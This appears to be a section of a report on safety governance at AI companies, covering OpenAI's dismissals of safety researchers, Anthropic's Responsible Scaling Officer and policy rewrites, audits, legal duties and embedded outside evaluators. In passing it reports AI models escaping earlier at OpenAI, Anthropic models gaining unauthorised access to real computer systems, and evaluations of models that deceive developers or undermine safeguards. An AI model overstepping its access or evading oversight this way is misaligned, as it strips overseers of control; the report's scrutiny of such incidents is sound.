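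Most of what is known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the models had behaved, but not how the managers had. The Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review, as OpenAI (2026) announced in July. The public doesn't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. Knowing this would help to show whether the committee can oversee safety at OpenAI or only review what has already gone wrong.

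### A resignation and three dismissals

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's job would have given him a good view of how the company handled evidence about its models, so his complaint deserves some weight. But "broken" could describe ignored warnings, hurried reports or bad relations between teams, which need different remedies. OpenAI's reply is consistent with its recent pauses, but a company can pause after a disaster and still discourage staff from raising smaller concerns.

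On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job.

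The two accounts could both be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule about information while trying to make the company safer, and OpenAI could have enforced the rule more strictly because it disliked what they were telling an outsider. An AI company does have secrets it should protect, including details of security flaws that an attacker could use. To judge the case, one would need to know what the three disclosed, whether METR already had permission to see it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who weren't working on safety. Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS led to an investigation by an accounting firm, but nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a comparable investigation of these dismissals.

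In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because colleagues have to guess what they are allowed to say, and saying less is safest. If managers don't accept a researcher's warning, outside evaluators are among the few people the researcher can turn to whose jobs don't depend on OpenAI's leadership. The company could reduce the damage by publishing what its staff may tell evaluators without asking first, and by having the board committee review any dismissal of a safety researcher who had recently raised a concern.

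## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

OpenAI's safety staff make recommendations and its chief executive decides, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The post comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk first published in September 2023. Both people known to have held it are co-founders with leading roles in building the company's models.

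### Duties

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the officer has six main duties:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
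- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy
- making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The officer therefore helps to write the rules, enforces them and interprets them. The power to approve development and deployment is stronger than any power OpenAI's framework gives its heads of safety. But the policy has no rules on the officer's qualifications or term, on who appoints, appraises and can remove the officer, or on what happens if the officer and Amodei, the chief executive, disagree. The officer has a veto if both must consent, but if Amodei can decide alone, the officer's approval is only advice.

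### Approving a Risk Report

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them. Internal experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

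The board and the Trust usually hear about the decision after it has been made. Their approval of the report is required only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Requiring more consent in this case is sensible, since every company could make the same argument while the total risk kept rising. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. If that judgment counts as interpreting the policy, the officer could in effect decide whether the board's consent is needed.

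Outside review is compulsory only when a model has crossed a very high threshold for automating research and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. The Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic still had METR, the evaluator that also investigated OpenAI's July incident, review parts of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) but removed nothing from it.

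As another safeguard, at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, so many people could notice if the officer approved something the evidence didn't support.

### Complaints about the officer

Employees who suspect a breach of the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. Anthropic has promised to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must receive it.

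In December 2025 such complaints went to Anthropic's president, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a group that campaigns for better protection of whistleblowers at AI companies. The president, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. The new rule is an improvement, but she is also on the board, and the rule doesn't require the board member to be independent. Someone from the board's safety and risk committee would be a better choice. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

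Employees have some reason to be careful with internal channels in general. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that people who had reported internally first made up 75% of those in successful whistleblowing cases in 2021, but 95% of documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same population, those who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. The two populations aren't quite the same, and a company can't punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about, so the real difference in risk is uncertain. Figures on how often Anthropic's staff use the channel, and what happens afterwards to those who use it, would be more informative. In December 2025, AIWI was still hoping that the company would publish them.

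### From McCandlish to Kaplan

Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer, held the post for the policy's first year. In October 2024 he passed it to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer (Anthropic, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024). Anthropic also advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to take on some of the officer's work by coordinating the many teams involved.

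In the same announcement, Anthropic admitted some lapses during McCandlish's year. One set of evaluations was three days late, and some tests didn't use standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but weak tests are more worrying because they make a model look less dangerous than it is.

Kaplan probably still holds the post. AIWI identified him as the officer in December 2025, and no successor is publicly known. In November 2026 he was still chief science officer, responsible for research, evaluating models and reducing risk, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). But that profile doesn't mention the title of Responsible Scaling Officer, and the policy doesn't name the holder.

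### Should the head of research have the job?

Kaplan is a theoretical physicist who worked on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. He guides Anthropic's long-term research and helps oversee the development of its foundational models, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). As Responsible Scaling Officer, he approves the results of research he helped plan.

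There is a good case for this arrangement. Researchers can't dismiss Kaplan as someone who doesn't understand their work, and he can move people onto a safety problem without asking another department. He should also hear about problems early. At OpenAI, by contrast, warnings in May and June 2026 did not reach the leaders who needed them.

Kaplan would also be hard to fire, because he is one of seven co-founders who together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Paul Moore had no comparable protection at HBOS, and an outsider who succeeded Kaplan as officer would not inherit his.

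The case against Kaplan is that he feels the production pressure he is supposed to resist. A delay holds up his own research and may reduce the value of the company he helped found. The founders received nearly $2 billion when Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. These interests could bias his judgement without his noticing. Nuclear plants that gave the advisor's job to a senior operator had a similar problem.

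Whether an independent officer or a head of research is the better choice depends on how many unsafe plans each would stop. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Amodei, deciding alone, would approve 30 of 100 unsafe plans. An independent officer with limited technical knowledge might stop half of those, leaving 15. A head of research might understand the danger in nearly all 30 but stop only a fifth because of a wish to see them succeed, leaving 24. If the head of research stopped two-thirds, only 10 would go through. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which of these shares is closest to Kaplan's, because the company doesn't publish the plans he rejected.

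Anthropic could avoid relying on one person's impartiality by adding a second officer whom the Trust appoints and who has no part in research. Kaplan would still contribute his expertise, and the company would need both officers' consent.

### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". This commitment implied that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

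Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three main reasons. Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as a security standard that the think tank RAND called "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

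Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but narrowed its promise. It now says it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors failed to match Anthropic's safeguards, and they preferred honesty to a promise the company would not keep. But they still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that the company would be "grading its own homework". They suggested requiring board approval before Anthropic deployed models above a certain capability level.

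Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but said it had broken promises that people had relied on and made future agreements between AI companies harder. In a companion article, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei later defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility.

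Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the company should have so much freedom to change its own limits. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The officer responsible for enforcing a pause is therefore one of the two people who can propose abolishing it, and Kaplan, who holds the post, also defended its abolition in public. Holden Karnofsky, another member of staff, led the work on the new version, and a board member defended it as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It isn't publicly known what Kaplan advised during the drafting, or whether any director or trustee objected.

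The officer's job is to uphold whatever the policy currently requires, which may not guarantee any particular level of safety. The Columbia investigators objected to the shuttle programme setting its own safety margins, and Anthropic's arrangement has much the same weakness.

In a similar earlier case, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. When Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025, the company had not fully defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old rule.

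Fixed pledges can also distort an officer's judgement. Williams and Freund point out that when crossing a threshold leads to a pause or very expensive safeguards, a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed one. Kaplan, who interprets the policy and helps lead the research, would have felt this incentive more than most. The rewrite reduced it, but also removed a rule the officer could have cited.

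### Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, the old policy required a detailed case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic decided that the model couldn't. It based this decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be useful, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

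Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, and published a report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one.

Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

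METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks that autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In response to the findings on acceleration, McCandlish, now chief architect, said that AI was speeding up research but that it was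 hard to say exactly how much.

The answer matters because crossing the threshold can make outside review compulsory and trigger the narrower promise to delay. As the officer, Kaplan has to interpret the threshold, and the research whose speed is in question is partly his own. It isn't known what he concluded.

Outside evaluators help with this conflict of interest. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help competitors. Readers of the public version therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

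### Delays, safeguards and a long gap

Anthropic has made expensive decisions for safety, but there is no public account of the officer stopping or delaying a model. The release of Claude Opus 4 comes closest to showing the officer's influence. Kaplan said the company's modelling suggested that the model might help someone make a virus like the one that causes COVID. Anthropic released it with stronger safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The policy seems to have changed how the company released the model, but nobody has said publicly whether Kaplan had to overcome any opposition.

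Amodei's own list of costly safety decisions includes strict biological safeguards and a delay to the Mythos model. The largest recent example was his announcement on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. It had also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company would use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90.

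This delay is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's pauses after security failures, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The delay also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when investors were watching closely. Still, Anthropic had recent failures to learn from, having reported three incidents that summer in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. News reports attribute the decision to Amodei and don't mention Kaplan, the scaling officer, who may have proposed the delay, supported it or argued against it.

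The August 2026 Risk Report revealed a serious gap in the safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges.

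This may not have broken the policy, which allowed access controls and monitoring instead of the full safeguards for sufficiently trusted users. But before 50,000 contractors get access, an officer should settle whether they are sufficiently trusted. It isn't publicly known when Kaplan learned of the gap. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it, but a safety officer with more time for the job might have found it sooner.

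### Coxon and Hubinger

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He later pledged to donate his equity (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested. The same newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

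Hubinger's two judgements are compatible, because the danger could come from later models. They also show a limit of approving models one at a time: an officer could correctly find each new model acceptable while the company moved steadily towards one that wasn't. It is mildly encouraging that Hubinger could say this publicly while working at Anthropic, although a junior employee might not feel as free to do so.

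Neither statement shows that Kaplan ignored a particular warning, and it isn't publicly known whether Coxon raised his concerns with Kaplan first. The noncompliance channel might not have helped, because it covers breaches of the policy and Coxon's objection was much broader. Since the February rewrite, going ahead without adequate safeguards isn't necessarily a breach. An employee who objects to such a decision would have to persuade the people who made it, or find a director or trustee willing to challenge them.

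## Safety posts across AI companies: studies, outside ratings and legal duties

Researchers who study technology companies have often interviewed employees who must persuade managers they have no power over. Most of these employees work on "responsible AI" or ethics, looking for problems such as biased decisions or invasions of privacy. The hazards are usually smaller than those Jared Kaplan deals with at Anthropic, but the job is similar because somebody else owns the product and decides when to launch it.

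### Ethics staff without authority

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at large technology and consulting companies. Engineers and product managers were generally friendly to the ethics staff, but the ethics staff still lost arguments, usually when their advice would delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team if it got in the way of a product.

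The companies also judged work by numbers. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to find proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw anyone produce such proof. As in the Starliner meetings, people with concerns had to show that something was unsafe. The same intern had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. Frequent reorganisation is particularly hard on advisers who depend on personal relationships, since a new manager has no obligation to them.

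Ethics staff won some arguments by making themselves useful. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Another found out who had influence in a team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results. Advice was also better received early in a project, when changing direction was easier. These tactics deal with Woods's "empty gun" because the adviser offers help as well as an objection. But they work only while the safer product is also the better one. Several interviewees had seen cases where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all, which is hard to present as an improvement to the feature.

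The results were therefore uneven. Ethics staff put their effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't, even though the teams that didn't care could easily have the worst problems. Academics had repeatedly criticised one director's part of his company for racially biased algorithms, but he told the researchers that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness staff.

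Speaking up also carried personal risks, and many interviewees thought these were greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. One man who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated. The study also doesn't count how often companies took the advice. It cites a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure doesn't show what share of recommendations were ignored, because the 80% would include an auditor who made 100 recommendations and saw 99 adopted.

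### More posts, but not much more support

These interviews are several years old, and companies have since created many more such posts. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, responsible AI work typically depended on individual enthusiasts. Studies since 2023 describe specialised engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, along with routine tests for bias. Managers at some companies now count good documentation when they measure performance.

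Support for this work has not kept up. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give it less priority than building AI. Teams are short of people, their posts are often insecure, and they have to fit their checks into the product team's timetable. Support is weaker at start-ups than at big companies.

Deng and colleagues also found a problem with selection. More than 120 papers report that even people responsible for this work often lack the knowledge it requires. Some of these people tried to remove bias by deleting a person's sex from the data, which may not help if other details reveal it. Others ran every fairness test in a software package without understanding what the tests measured. An engineer who notices such a mistake has good reason to trust that adviser's next warning less. A company that wants its engineers to listen may therefore need to hire or train better advisers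 as well as give them more authority.

Regulation was one reason managers paid for the work, because staff could present a check as a condition of selling the product. In the Australian research on industrial safety, managers gave low ratings to safety professionals who cited the law, but a manager can dislike hearing about the law in an argument and still approve a budget because of it. Appeals to long-term profit also helped secure funding, though practitioners thought these appeals tended to produce superficial compliance.

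Researchers may choose to study places with problems, and several papers may cover the same company, so the figure of 120 papers doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments. The studies give a good idea of what ethics staff complain about, but they can't show how much more often engineers would follow ethics staff's advice if those staff had higher rank or a larger budget.

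Better procedures alone may achieve little. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes researchers who set out in 2023 to improve a technology organisation's templates and checklists for responsible AI. After sitting in on governance and project meetings, they decided that the bigger problem was practitioners' resistance to the whole process. The study covers only one organisation, but a shorter form is unlikely to persuade people who think the process doesn't apply to them.

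### Scoring the written policies

Developers of the most advanced models publish frameworks that explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

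The gap between ordinary and best practice was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who advises or challenges them, and who checks the results. The median there was 20%, compared with 75% for a company that matched the best framework on each point. This is mildly encouraging, because an AI company can copy a bank's committee or reporting line without a scientific breakthrough.

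One criterion was whether the company had an equivalent of a bank's chief risk officer. Anthropic received 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 received 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it properly. The other eight companies, apparently including OpenAI, received nothing. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Companies often wrote in their frameworks that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

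Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. They also checked whether companies had made a commitment, not how good it was. A company could therefore raise its score by describing a post even if nobody listens to the person who holds it. HBOS had a head of regulatory risk, and many American banks had chief risk officers who supported the riskiest derivatives.

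The two leading companies' scores don't match the evidence about their decisions. Anthropic scored well for its officer, but there is no public record of the officer stopping or delaying a model. OpenAI apparently scored zero on the same criterion, although its Safety and Security Committee has twice requested a delay. The presence or absence of one post is therefore a poor guide to whether a company takes advice. This doesn't make the rating wrong, because OpenAI might have done better on a criterion about committees. The scores are also a year old, and both companies have since published new documents.

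Other ratings cover more than the frameworks. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, used 33 indicators in six areas when Stelling and colleagues described it. Such an index can reflect a company's conduct to some extent, but it depends largely on what outsiders can see. The most useful facts would be internal, such as how often safety staff objected to a plan and what happened next.

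*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each important decision, the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it and whether anybody could still stop it. The public would see a summary that names the person who decided but not the people who objected, so that a junior employee could object without being publicly identified. An outside supervisor would see the full record, including the objectors' names. Companies would also report how many decisions changed after a challenge.

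That number measures heeded advice almost directly, but managers could inflate it by proposing a plan they expected to change. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that people can game such measures, and mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients. They propose judging a company on whether it answered the warning in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic, even if the decision turned out badly.

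### Auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check whether a company's risk management works. They report to the board of directors, typically through its audit committee, rather than to the executives whose systems they examine. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should adopt this arrangement, which most listed companies in other industries already have.

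Unlike a safety officer, an internal auditor doesn't normally advise on whether to release a particular model. The auditor might instead review the last 20 objections from safety staff and check whether a manager replied, who made the decision and whether the company did what it promised. This would give the board information that didn't come from the people who made those decisions. OpenAI's board committee could use such a source, because it has little to go on besides the company's own account. Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive complaints from whistleblowers.

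In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance, including how it escalates warnings and who can override a control. Tests of models give the most direct information about danger, but they need rare expertise, delay releases and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper, cause less delay and stay useful for longer. Unlike tests of models, they could also show whether anyone listens to the safety staff.

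A yearly audit would still be slow. According to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, major models come out about every 110 days, so a company could release three between audits. More frequent audits would take up more of the safety staff's time. An outside auditor is more independent than an internal one, but giving an outside firm access to secret information creates a security risk. As a compromise, a company could employ its own head of audit and bring in outside specialists.

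Schuett names three limits of audits: they add friction, they are only as good as the auditors' ability to spot bad practice, and senior managers can capture the auditors. Capture could happen without anyone giving an improper order. An auditor who needs executives' cooperation to get documents, and who may want a management job later, has reasons to phrase a finding gently. Reporting to the board helps only if the directors are willing to hear bad news about the chief executive, and at a founder-led company they may not be.

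Research on other industries has linked internal audit to stronger controls and better financial results, but well-run companies may simply invest more in audit. The studies of bank risk officers have the same weakness.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Under the Code's eighth commitment, signatories must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at each level of the company and give those people appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. They must also promote a healthy risk culture, in which employees can question decisions without retaliation.

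The commitment also covers assurance. Gomez and colleagues explain that somebody has to assess whether the company's risk management is adequate and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The Code lets the company choose how to do this, for example through internal audit. It also doesn't define how many staff or how much money is appropriate, so a regulator would find it much easier to prove that a post is missing than that it is underfunded.

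California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues report that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is trivial for companies that sign computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The rule may also discourage companies from making commitments, because each one adds a way to be fined. A company whose framework promised that a safety officer would approve every release could be fined for skipping that approval, while a competitor whose framework never mentioned an officer would not run that risk.

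SB 53 is more specific about protecting staff. It forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their officers and directors about its reports at least quarterly.

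This protects safety officers in particular, which is unusual. But much of a safety officer's work is giving smaller warnings, such as that a test needs another week, and a manager who resents those can still write a poor appraisal. The law also doesn't list outside evaluators among those a protected employee can report to, so an employee who told METR about a danger would have a weaker claim to protection than one who told the attorney general. Researchers such as Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models rather than on their safety, may not be covered at all.

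Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a company to give its safety officer an approval right. Lawsuits may reveal more than either. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Testimony in an earlier case made public the committee's two requests for a delay. If the California case goes to trial, it could similarly show who warned whom and what managers replied.

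### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators could watch models during training, talk to staff, and verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments. Like BP's safety specialists after the Macondo blowout, they would work on site but report to someone else.

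Anthropic's access scheme for outside evaluators began with METR in October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

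OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. The other two are Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, and Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems. The terms differ considerably:

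| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, tests and results |
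| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's arrangement is much narrower than Altman promised. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

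The limits on talking to staff may do the most damage. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the Apollo team, the team must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee whose manager has rejected a warning would have to reach the assessors through the company, and few would be keen to try after the October dismissals. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to more employees, but they first need to know whom to ask for.

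In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Three examine the models or the tests, and Goodfire's seems to him much like contract work for OpenAI. The evaluators could find a dangerous model without learning whether OpenAI's staff had already warned about it.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism. They also describe some protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses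 to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

Anthropic has come much closer to its promise, although it also chooses its evaluators. Its use of redactions will show how well it keeps that promise. METR's heavily redacted report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from an earlier project, separate from the embedded programme, according to a statement by McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On paper, Anthropic has narrower power to redact the work of METR's embedded team, but it is too early to know how it will use that power.

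These assessors can't stop a training run or a release; evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop", as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it. They can make a warning more embarrassing to ignore, because they can publish it and their careers don't depend on the company. They need time to do this. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' analysis was often wrong or missing key details.

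### Staying or leaving

People who agree about the danger of AI disagree about what to do. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, although he says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite both men as evidence that the worry comes from people doing the work.

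When a researcher who makes models more capable resigns, the company loses some speed until it hires a replacement, whereas losing someone who tests models for danger may remove a check without slowing the company down. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised concerns during internal testing. If the people most worried about safety had already left, their replacements might have found the same faults and thought them acceptable.

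The case for leaving is stronger if the advice rarely changes anything. A respected safety researcher can make a company look more careful than it is, which helps it recruit staff and reassure governments. Employees who stay also find it harder to reconsider as their salary and shares accumulate. The ethics worker who left his company before he had to become a whistleblower had concluded that he would be blamed for harm he had no power to prevent. An employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast can't fix that by improving one company's tests.

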